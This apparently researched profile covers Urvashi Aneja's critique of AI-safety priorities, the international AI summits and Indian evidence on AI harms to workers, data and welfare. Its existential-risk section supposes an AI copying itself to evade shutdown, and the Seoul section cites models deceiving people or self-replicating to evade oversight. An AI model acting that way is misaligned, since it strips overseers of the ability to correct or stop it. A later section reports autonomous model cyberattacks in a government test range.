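# Urvashi Aneja on AI Safety, Global Inequality and the Governance of AI in India

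## Urvashi Aneja, her organisations and the AI summits

Urvashi Aneja is an Indian social scientist who studies how artificial intelligence and other digital technologies affect people in India and the rest of the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. (She also calls it the "majority world".) She argues that the rich countries and large technology companies leading the debate about AI risk give too much weight to the chance that AI destroys humanity, and too little to the harm that AI systems already do in places with weak institutions. She has drawn attention partly because of the timing of the international AI summits. Britain hosted the first, about extreme risks, in 2023, and New Delhi hosted the first in the Global South in February 2026. By then Aneja sat on several public committees on technology, and the news site TechCrunch had included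 her in its 2024 list of influential women in AI, according to her biography at Digital Futures Lab, the research organisation she runs.

### Career

Aneja earned her first degree in philosophy and literature at Utrecht University, then an MPhil and a doctorate in politics and international relations at Oxford. In her profile on Authory, a site where writers collect their work, she says she taught at universities for eight years, as a lecturer at St Hilda's College, Oxford, and as an associate professor of international relations at O.P. Jindal Global University in India. She came to AI as a political scientist, and her stated aim reflects that training. She writes in the profile that she wants to expose the "value conflicts and power asymmetries" that keep the gains of technology from spreading more fairly.

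In 2017 she founded Tandem Research, a collective working on technology, society and sustainability, and she directed it until 2021. She was still teaching at Jindal for some of that time, according to an early World Economic Forum biography, *Dr Urvashi Aneja*, which also lists a visiting fellowship at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. She was also an associate fellow in the Asia-Pacific programme of Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, where she published an early criticism of the Indian government's AI policy, *The Problem With India’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy* (Aneja, 2019). Chatham House now lists her as a former associate fellow, but an older biography from Digital Futures Lab lists the post as current, which is probably why the affiliation still turns up.

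Aneja set up Digital Futures Lab in Goa in September 2021. Its partners have included the Omidyar Network, the Rockefeller Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Futures Lab* (2023). The lab calls itself a "research and advisory firm" on its website, and Aneja advises governments and companies as well as criticising them. Her studies at Tandem and at the lab supply much of the Indian evidence for her argument.

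Her more recent biography, from 2024 or later, lists her as a member of the Telangana state government's committee on responsible and ethical AI and of a United Nations committee on safe digital public infrastructure (the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public services rely on). She also advises the Global Index on Responsible AI. IIT Madras' *Urvashi Aneja*, a staff page at a leading Indian engineering institute, lists her as an associate research fellow at its Centre for Responsible AI. Earlier she served on expert committees that the Indian government convened on AI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Urvashi Aneja* also records. She has therefore worked on AI within official bodies as well as in civil society. At the New Delhi summit she was an adviser to MAP-AI, a civil society initiative, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Our Advisors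 for MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026), and she launched a research network there with an Indian government official on stage.

### Frontier AI, existential risk and present harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments agreed on roughly that meaning in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some specialised systems with dangerous abilities. A model at the frontier one year is an ordinary product a year or two later, and by then it may be running in a clinic or a welfare office where nobody thinks of it as frontier AI.

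Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers when its operators try to shut it down and keeps pursuing an aim that no one can correct. In May 2023 more than 100 professors of AI, along with other scholars and AI executives, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the volunteers who gathered the signatures wrote in TIME that the most common objection they heard was that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does now. Aneja makes a version of this objection.

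Not every extreme risk is existential. If someone used an AI model to help build a biological weapon and killed a million people, humanity would recover from the catastrophe. The governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not mention extinction. Critics and defenders of the summits have both tended to blur the distinction, which affects how much of the summits' early work an argument against existential risk applies to.

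Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a biased decision about a job. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in New Delhi at the launch of Aneja's network, according to Digital Watch's report and transcript of the session, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). When a pregnant woman reports that her waters have broken, the words in some local languages translate literally as "thrown away water". An AI health assistant that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency, though Sibande did not cite an actual case. Aneja has made the related point that people who are missing from the data still have to live with the decisions of systems trained on other people's data. She said this to the news outlet Context, and Digital Futures Lab reproduces the remark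 in *Racist sexist casteist Is AI bad news for India*.

"AI safety" therefore has two senses. The narrow one is preventing extreme harm from frontier models, for example by testing whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. The broad one covers harm of any size from AI, so it includes checking whether the health assistant understands the woman in labour. Aneja uses the broad sense. At the New Delhi launch, she talked about making AI "safe and trustworthy" in health care, schools and courts where institutions have little capacity and many people cannot read well. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, also included environmental damage at the same session. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees AI ethics at the technology services company Cognizant, complained there that safety has no clear definition. He was right to raise this, because two officials can both promise to fund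 AI safety and then hire different people to run different tests.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government, then led by Rishi Sunak, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company leaders and academics. The official subject was the safe development of frontier AI, and the participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability especially pressing, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

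Twenty-eight countries, including India, China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The attending countries also backed a scientific report on the state of the field, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments agreed with AI companies that states should test new models before release. Britain presented its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a public body for such testing.

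The Bletchley Declaration also covered everyday harms, which people who remember the summit as a meeting about doomsday tend to forget. Near the top, the signatories noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks "in those domains of daily life". They also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and called all these issues "critically important". During the summit, participants asked for current harms to get the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and some raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. Britain gave its new institute a remit that covered safety in the broad sense, from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

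After listing their concerns, however, the signatories set an agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk", and the scientific report and the testing plan were also about frontier models. For bias and discrimination, the chair's summary mostly pointed to work in other bodies, such as the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. This division of labour was defensible, since other institutions existed for those problems and almost none existed for frontier models. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners did announce an £80 million collaboration to support responsible AI across Africa, but the new initiatives were mostly for frontier risk. This emphasis provoked a reaction almost at once. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), a critical essay on the summits, the focus on future existential dangers ended up "spurring heated debate"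 about existing harms.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, and its main subject was still extreme risk. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. They also promised to publish frameworks for measuring those risks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for "severe risks". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of such risks, a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or replicating itself.

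But the wording had begun to widen. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) set innovation and inclusivity beside safety as related goals. The leaders who promised this inclusion represented ten countries and the EU, and, a little awkwardly, none of the ten belongs to the Global South. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined the ministers' statement the next day, so the Global South was excluded only at the leaders' level.

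### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit, with India as co-host. The summit ended on 11 February 2025, and its title no longer included the word "safety". Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit*, an article for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The delegates discussed the energy that AI consumes and planned an observatory, but Krishnamurthy wrote that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined.

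Much of the Paris summit was about investment. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* says the meeting celebrated large funding commitments and treated regulation as a possible obstacle to progress. Some policymakers date the shift from governance to commerce to this summit, but the Seoul texts suggest that it had started in a milder form nine months earlier.

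### New Delhi, February 2026

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Its official themes were "People, Planet and Progress", and more than 100 countries took part in the working groups, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026). It was far larger than its predecessors. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with a little over 1,000 at the Paris summit.

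The main product was the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on sharing AI's benefits. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China. Three more joined within days, which is why some reports give 88 and others 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) explains. Its seven headings include wider access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions.

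The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety", "risk", "harm" or "bias". This complicates any simple account in which attention moved from distant dangers to the troubles of the poor, because the drafters in New Delhi dropped discrimination and privacy along with catastrophic risk. The text that India signed at Bletchley covers present harms more fully.

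A separate set of company promises came closer to Aneja's concerns. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are also voluntary, Indian and foreign AI firms agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan (2026) in an interview for *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, was less pleased. Brakel said people in the corridors had urgently discussed a present harm, child safety, as well as national security and loss of control, but none of this reached the official outcome.

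India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, used the summit to reject centralised global oversight and to urge other countries to build on American technology. Nolan found that the summit often felt like a trade fair.

Holding the summit in the Global South did not by itself bring critics like Aneja into the main discussions. Alanoca and Okolo, who sympathise with the aim of a less Western agenda, report that the organisers kept civil society groups out of those discussions on the day the chief executives of large technology companies appeared. They add that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, but also note that the summit was the first in the series to admit people without an invitation.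 Aneja's session, the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, ran from 5 to 6 p.m. on the last day.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 at the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance. He also called there for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Switzerland wants the participation of developing countries to be one of the summit's main questions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The threats Rösti mentioned were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

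## Her case against putting existential risk first, and the replies

Aneja argues mainly that countries such as India are adopting AI faster than they can build the regulators and complaint systems that would catch its mistakes. She also thinks the companies selling AI have used alarm about catastrophe to keep control of the technology. Her case does not depend on showing that AI could never destroy humanity.

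### The argument

The most concise statement of this position is in India Today's *It's Time for a Radical Rethink* (2024). The online copies have no byline, and Aneja may not have written it. The essay resembles what she has said under her own name, but it is blunter about existential risk than her signed work for the same magazine. The writer calls both the enthusiasm about AI and the "doomsday scenarios" misleading exaggerations that distract people from current harms and make it harder to build the capacities and partnerships that AI in the public interest would need.

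Aneja thinks this matters more in India than in rich countries. In industrialised economies, many of the main uses of AI are in business. In India, its promoters present it as a way to "leapfrog" old development problems, as millions of people did when they got mobile phones without first owning a landline, so developers aim it at gaps in health care and education. An accountant can fix an invoice that an office program garbles, but a village clinic may have a diagnostic tool because it lacks a doctor, and there may then be no doctor near enough to notice the tool's mistakes.

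Aneja says a country can skip a technology such as landlines but not the slow work of building institutions. A regulator needs trained inspectors and legal powers, and patients need somewhere to complain. In young democracies like India, the institutions for dealing with AI's harms are weak and fragmented. The incentive to strengthen them is also weak, because of a belief that India missed the earlier industrial revolutions and must not miss this one.

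Aneja made the points about services and institutions herself when she launched her network in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she added that many Global South countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes in the near term. She called AI's opportunities immense, but complained that the countries with the most to gain from it have the least say in global efforts to make it safe.

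In her signed essay, *Aligning AI with the Public Interest* (Aneja, 2026), she writes that by the end of 2025 it was hard to believe that meaningful rules were coming, although AI had become no safer. She says regulation stalled because geopolitical anxiety, economic competition and corporate influence outweighed political will. In the United States, federal regulators stepped back to protect American companies' lead over China. The European Union softened its commitments because it feared losing capital and falling behind. She argues that large technology companies posed as national champions, "amplifying fears of existential AI risk" while presenting themselves as the only ones able to manage it.

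Aneja's complaint in 2026 was about power, whereas the unsigned essay from 2024 was concerned with distraction. People who are frightened of AI may pay it a great deal of attention and still decide to leave it to the companies that claim to understand it. Evidence that the public can worry about several things at once would therefore weaken the essay's complaint but have little bearing on Aneja's.

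There is little public record of what Aneja said about the Bletchley and Seoul summits at the time. In early 2024 she appeared with Maria Ressa, the Nobel peace laureate, in an episode of Al Jazeera's *The AI Series*. The episode covered AI's existing effects on labour, democracy and the environment in the Global South, and why countries should do more than try to catch up with the North.

Other critics did attack Bletchley directly. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the month of the summit, attributes the turn towards catastrophic risk partly to the influence of US technology companies. It also mentions practical obstacles for delegates from the Global South, such as travel costs and an average three-week wait for a British visa.

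Much of Aneja's argument would hold even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were high. India would still need regulators, and clinics would still need tools that work. Her case for more attention to present harms is therefore stronger than the case for less attention to extreme ones. A critic who wants less attention to extreme harms must also show that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about everyday harm, or that the catastrophes are too speculative to plan for.

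### Why the Global South might worry about extreme risks

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) reach the opposing conclusion in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. One can argue for this conclusion starting from Aneja's own premise that institutions in these countries are weak.

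The extreme harms that governments worry about cross borders. A pathogen made with an AI model's help in one country will infect people in others, and a hacking tool works on any hospital that has not updated its software. A country with few intensive-care beds and security engineers would suffer more from either and take longer to recover. If India's institutions are too weak to catch a faulty diagnostic tool, they are also too weak to cope with an engineered epidemic. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the harm arrives will start too late.

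Another reply concerns scale. India has about 1.4 billion people, so if AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, the expected loss in India alone is 14 million lives, far more than anyone attributes to biased or faulty AI systems. There are good reasons to distrust this calculation, since nobody knows the real probability and multiplying a guess by a whole population can make almost any other problem look trivial. But a critic who rejects it has to explain why the probability is much lower than 1 per cent, and the urgency of present harms does not show that.

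A further objection is that it would be pointless for India to worry about frontier AI, because the companies that build it are in the United States and China. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) reject this. They worry that ever larger systems could pursue goals that conflict with human values and do damage on a global scale. They argue that countries such as India could have real influence over how the world governs that danger, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because Global South countries have often shaped multilateral rules before.

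Some officials in the Global South have wanted that influence for themselves. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session at the New Delhi summit on how developing economies could avoid becoming "rule-takers" as frontier AI outpaces the institutions meant to govern it. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan envoy, said at the launch of Aneja's network that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international group of AI safety institutes. In his words, "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". If other governments dismiss frontier safety as a rich country's worry, they leave those two countries and few companies to decide what counts as safe.

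In a September 2025 commentary on safety in what it calls Global Majority countries, Brookings made the more commercial argument that work on safety and security can enable innovation. This addresses the fear of missing out. A health ministry that has seen a system tested in its patients' languages has a better reason to buy it, and is less likely to abandon AI altogether after a scandal. Aneja would probably agree, since in New Delhi she described safety as part of the infrastructure for "inclusive AI adoption". But the argument works better for everyday harms than for extreme ones, because testing whether a model would help an amateur make a virus does not help a clinic choose software.

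### Does attention to extreme risk crowd out present harms?

The simplest reason to think so comes from an essay in the magazine Undark, which grants that society could in theory attend to both kinds of harm but argues that in practice money and attention are finite. The essay also points out that the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction called for making the risk a global "priority", which means putting it ahead of something else.

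Singh and Vale made a version of this argument before ChatGPT existed, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They wrote that researchers, mostly in the North, were using limited funds to estimate when superintelligence might arrive, while people in the South faced dangers from existing AI. They gave three examples. Armies were using partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa. Chatbots were taking over call-centre work in countries such as the Philippines, where laid-off workers get little public support. And AI hardware was adding to the electronic waste that ends up in poorer countries.

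Singh and Vale think some risks attract researchers because they are "sexy", meaning sudden, easy to picture and flattering to people who like technical solutions. That seems right as a description of how attention works. They are less convincing when they place harms in the Global South on the same level as the end of humanity. A region that loses its call centres may suffer badly, but people can repair the damage, and existential risk originally meant losses that nobody can repair. They argue more convincingly that danger depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as on the size of the threat. This is also true of an engineered epidemic, so the point supports Abungu and colleagues too.

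The best direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

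The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI and that talk of extinction uses it up.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the debate that concerns Aneja. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, so the experiments could not show the effects of years of such coverage. None of them had to divide a research budget or decide what ministers would discuss at a summit, where time spent on one subject leaves less for others. And respondents in Britain and the United States may not think like people in India, where people have different hopes for AI and fewer may have heard of its failures.

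Lawmaking is a more relevant test, and in at least one case, the EU's AI Act, fear of catastrophe did not keep everyday harms out of the law. European legislators finished the Act in the months around the Bletchley summit, when public alarm about extinction was near its height. The Act restricts the use of AI in hiring, welfare and policing, and also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks.

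The evidence from the summits is more mixed. Most of the new institutions at Bletchley did focus on frontier risk. But if alarm about catastrophe had been holding back attention to present harms, that attention should have grown once the alarm faded, and it did not. By the New Delhi summit, adoption and development had replaced safety as the organising idea, according to Bhatt's *From Safety to Impact* (2026) and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The summit's declaration left out both bias and catastrophe.

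It is hard to infer cause from four summits, especially since a change of government in Washington altered much else between Seoul and Paris. In the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran also contests the view that India left frontier risks behind. He co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. Still, both kinds of safety seem to have lost ground at the same time to the race for investment and market share. Aneja's 2026 essay describes that race better than the distraction theory does.

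### Are extreme risks still speculative?

In January 2024 it was reasonable to call most AI catastrophe scenarios speculative, because few people had measured abilities close to those the scenarios involved. By the end of 2026, whether that description was still reasonable depended on the risk.

The evidence is strongest for computer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported its latest results in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising break-ins. This one imitated a company's network with hardened defences, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 worth of computing to do it. An earlier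 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A bank with a good security team would be a harder target, but many hospitals and local governments, in India and elsewhere, have no such team, so the absence of defenders is fairly realistic for them. Aneja's point about weak institutions is therefore a reason to treat this frontier risk as more pressing.

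The evidence looks different in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices in a real laboratory attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the others, which is not a significant difference.

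The trial does not settle the matter. Few people finished in either group, so only a very large effect would have shown up clearly, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The models were also from mid-2025. In cybersecurity, less than eight months passed between the first success on the weakly defended network and the defeat of the hardest one, so a null result for models more than a year old is weak evidence about current ones. However, a model can try thousands of attacks on a computer in an afternoon, while lab work still needs a person to handle the pipettes and keep the cells alive, and better advice may improve that work only slowly.

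Both results are concrete evidence of the risk of severe misuse, but neither is about extinction. The case for worrying about loss of control still rests more on argument, since a model that breaks into a network on instruction has not escaped anyone's control. Existential risk is therefore still partly speculative, as the India Today writer said, but much of what the safety institutes test no longer is.

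### Does a company's interest make its warning less believable?

Others have made the same point as Aneja's remark about large companies in her 2026 essay. In a piece for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Karen Hao describes a story in which AI companies must have supreme control of the technology because a "bad actor" might otherwise use it to wipe out humanity. Undark's essay shows how the same fear can weaken regulation. US policymakers who believe AI is that dangerous may conclude that they must not let China develop it first, and so avoid any rule that might slow American firms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the statement on extinction and also warned that his company might leave Europe if the rules there became too heavy.

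None of this shows that the warning is false. When companies with something to sell issue a warning, the sensible response is to check the evidence, and some evidence now comes from people who do not sell AI. The British institute is a public body, and many of those who signed the statement on extinction were professors. The institute tests models that companies provide, and some academics have ties to industry, but the institute and the professors are independent enough that the warning no longer depends on the companies' word.

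AI companies also have reasons to avoid raising alarm. A firm that wants to sell AI to hospitals gains from calm customers, and one that wants to avoid regulation may gain from playing down the danger. Amir Banifatemi, who works in the industry at Cognizant, said in New Delhi that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If he is right, companies can warn publicly about catastrophe while spending too little on preventing it.

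Motive matters much more for the companies' second claim, as Aneja describes it, that only they can manage the risk, because that claim is about who should hold power and they profit directly if governments believe it. The claim also doesn't follow from the danger. If frontier models could do catastrophic damage, they need outside testing and binding rules, because a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own product.

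Aneja and some of the people who fear extinction disagree about which harms should come first, but both want someone other than the companies to decide how fast AI develops. In her 2026 essay she complains that calls from civil society to slow AI development are increasingly dismissed as naive, and that companies have a commercial interest in making the current path look inevitable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, asked in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies carried on.

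## Jobs, data and public services: the Indian evidence

Aneja studied what technology would do to Indian jobs before she wrote much about AI safety. In 2018 Tandem Research examined emerging technologies and the future of work in India for the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The question is different in India because most people there work informally, without a contract or social insurance. Robots are unlikely to replace street vendors, but vendors' children may suffer if automation removes the factory jobs they hoped to get.

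### Jobs

In her 2019 article for Chatham House, Aneja predicted that AI in industry would hurt most of India's workers, mainly through trade. Poor countries have often moved people out of farming by employing them in factories that make cheap goods for export, and low wages attract those factories. If machines do the work, wages matter less, and a company can bring production home to a rich country. Aneja wrote that this "re-shoring" had already begun in many industries. She expected too few new skilled jobs to make up for the losses, and doubted that a middle-aged labourer could retrain in time to take one.

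She gave no figures for re-shoring, and later evidence counts against that part of her forecast. Apple's suppliers have greatly expanded iPhone assembly in India since 2019, partly because companies want to depend less on China. One industry can't represent the whole economy, and India might have gained even more factories without automation. But politics has moved factories in ways that could not be predicted from the cost of machines.

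*ICT India Working Paper 11* starts from the same low wages and predicts that automation will cause little job loss for decades, because Indian labour is too cheap to be worth replacing with expensive equipment, especially in the informal sector. But it also predicts that automation may remove the jobs that have let poorer people move up, which is close to Aneja's worry.

Both forecasts were mainly about machines that employers have to buy and install. A chatbot needs no new machinery, so low wages protect a call-centre worker much less than a bricklayer. The Indians most exposed to current AI may therefore be office workers with some education, whom Aneja's article hardly considered. Her forecast of broad harm to workers remains unproven. Hammer and Karmakar (2021), in *Automation, AI and the Future of Work in India*, called the subject "much-hyped but under researched" in emerging economies.

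### Missing people, missing data

Aneja's other objection to the government's strategy, about data, has held up better. The strategy proposed AI for health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. She replied that India's records in these areas were fragmented, out of date or unrepresentative. At the time, women made up less than 30 per cent of India's internet users and only 14 per cent of rural women owned a mobile phone, so a system trained on such records will have little data about women without phones or internet access.

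Her example was Watson, IBM's AI system, which the Manipal Hospitals group had adopted to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. IBM had trained it on data from American patients, and physicians warned of a strong risk of misdiagnosis in India. Aneja reported their warning but cited no actual misdiagnoses.

Aneja thought the gap would only partly close as more Indians go online, because most people find work, health care and social protection through informal channels that leave no usable record. For example, a woman who owns a smartphone may still see a healer who keeps no notes.

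Six years later, *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Shah, 2025) tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, on caste and occupation across all of India's districts. People from marginalised castes appeared in the models' output significantly less often than their share of the working population would suggest. Shah thinks this may reflect India's digital divide. The result fits Aneja's argument, although under-representation in a model's text does not by itself show that the model has led to a wrong decision about anyone.

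Eco-Business' *Racist, sexist, casteist* describes how such gaps could cause harm. Some mobile apps map unsafe areas from users' reports. Their users are mostly middle class and tend to mark slums and the neighbourhoods of Muslims and Dalits (castes once treated as "untouchable") as dangerous. This could lead to heavier policing of people who never used the apps.

Aneja also complained in 2019 that India had no data protection framework. The country has since passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The government published the rules in November 2025 and is bringing the Act into force in stages. Aneja also doubted whether people who read with difficulty can give informed consent at all, and this concern applies to the new law as much as to the old drafts.

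### Who does the work and who keeps control

The AI supply chain is the data, labour, minerals, energy, chips and computing that go into an AI system. Aneja objects that countries in the Global South provide much of the raw material while companies elsewhere keep most of the profit and nearly all the control.

In 2019 Aneja pointed to a new class of badly paid jobs, such as labelling data for AI systems to learn from and removing offensive posts from websites. Indians were already among the largest groups of workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people by the task.

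Some of the most detailed recent evidence on this work comes from Venezuela. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) drew on interviews with 38 data workers, including a couple who labelled images at home with their two children. Their 13-year-old son started on an old school computer and eventually earned 18 cents. The family's best day, in December 2020, brought in $20. By the summer of 2021 they could not earn the $5 a week that one platform required before paying them. They were grateful for the money while it lasted, which complicates a simple account of exploitation, but they had no say when the rates fell. Venezuela's economy had collapsed, so these earnings are a poor guide to Indian ones, but Indian workers on such platforms can lose their income in the same way.

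Aneja returned to the question of control in May 2026 at re:publica, a digital society conference in Berlin. The programme text for *It's Happening to Us, Not With Us* (Aneja, 2026) describes an industry moving through welfare systems, courts and critical infrastructure in the Global South with "minimal testing, transparency or accountability", and includes the question of who gets to define harm. The conference's announcement, *#rp26 speaker Urvashi Aneja* (re:publica, 2026), calls the Global South a "testing ground" and mentions "digital colonialism". These are the organisers' words, but the announcement also quotes Aneja asking why only a few can influence a future that belongs to everyone.

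Aneja develops the economic side of the argument with two colleagues at her lab, Gupta and John, in *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, a 2025 chapter for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). They observe that even local AI firms rely on a few technology giants for cloud computing and developer tools. India, Indonesia and Thailand are building domestic alternatives. Aneja, Gupta and John support public alternatives but doubt that trying to match the giants' spending is the best use of public money. They prefer smaller systems that do one task well with carefully chosen data and run without the giants' clouds. These would be cheaper, but they cannot replace general-purpose models for every use, so some dependence would remain.

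### The case for optimism

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, thinks criticism of this kind can miss what people in the Global South gain from AI. "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair," she says in D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*. Arora describes Afghan women, whom the Taliban have shut out of schools and public life, using chatbots for study and companionship. Gay people in countries that criminalise them can ask a chatbot whether their feelings are normal. In India, women who do paid work and most of the housework ask chatbots what to cook in fifteen minutes for elderly in-laws and children with different needs.

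Arora acknowledges that chatbots make things up, but she argues that a flawed tutor is better than none for a child whose parents never went to school and cannot pay for lessons. She also says that in many cases AI already provides better services than public institutions do, and that governments should respond by reforming those institutions.

Aneja and colleagues look at the same people as Arora but worry more, because someone with no other source of information cannot check a wrong answer. Each side is right about some uses. A bad recipe may spoil a meal and a wrong answer in algebra may lose a student a few marks, so a tool that is usually right is worth having for these tasks. With a dangerous symptom, confident bad advice may be worse than none if it keeps a patient at home. Arora offers examples but no measurements, and would need evidence of how often advice is wrong to extend the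 argument to medicine.

Arora is closer to Aneja on power. She blames the "hyper-concentration of power in very few hands" more than the technology, and wants better protection for children and against deepfakes. Aneja has also named a benefit of AI that Arora would recognise, telling Fondation Hirondelle's *Ai enables a more diversified news ecosystem* that it could bring news to Indians who do not speak the dominant languages.

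Nearly all of Arora's examples also involve people who choose to use AI and can stop. A family cannot opt out when its government uses an algorithm to decide whether it gets cheap rice, and it already had a ration card before the government brought in the algorithm.

### How an algorithm took away ration cards in Telangana

The best-documented Indian case of this kind is Samagra Vedika, a system that the southern state of Telangana uses to check who qualifies for welfare. The evidence comes from an investigation by Al Jazeera and the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds reporting, rather than from Aneja's lab. The findings are in the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

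The company Posidex built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who used it to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. To get a ration card, a family must have a low income and not own a car, among other conditions. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. Under the new process, they also had to consult Samagra Vedika, which searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family is too well off.

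The hard part is deciding whether two records belong to the same person, because clerks spell and abbreviate Indian names in many ways. Amnesty International (2024) describes the technique, entity resolution. The software first groups similar records, because checking every pair among 30 million records would take about 450 trillion comparisons. It then scores how alike two records are, using names, addresses and dates of birth, and a machine-learning model estimates whether they match. The software combines matching records into one profile. If it accepts looser matches, it will find more people who conceal that they own a car, but it will also wrongly list more people as car owners.

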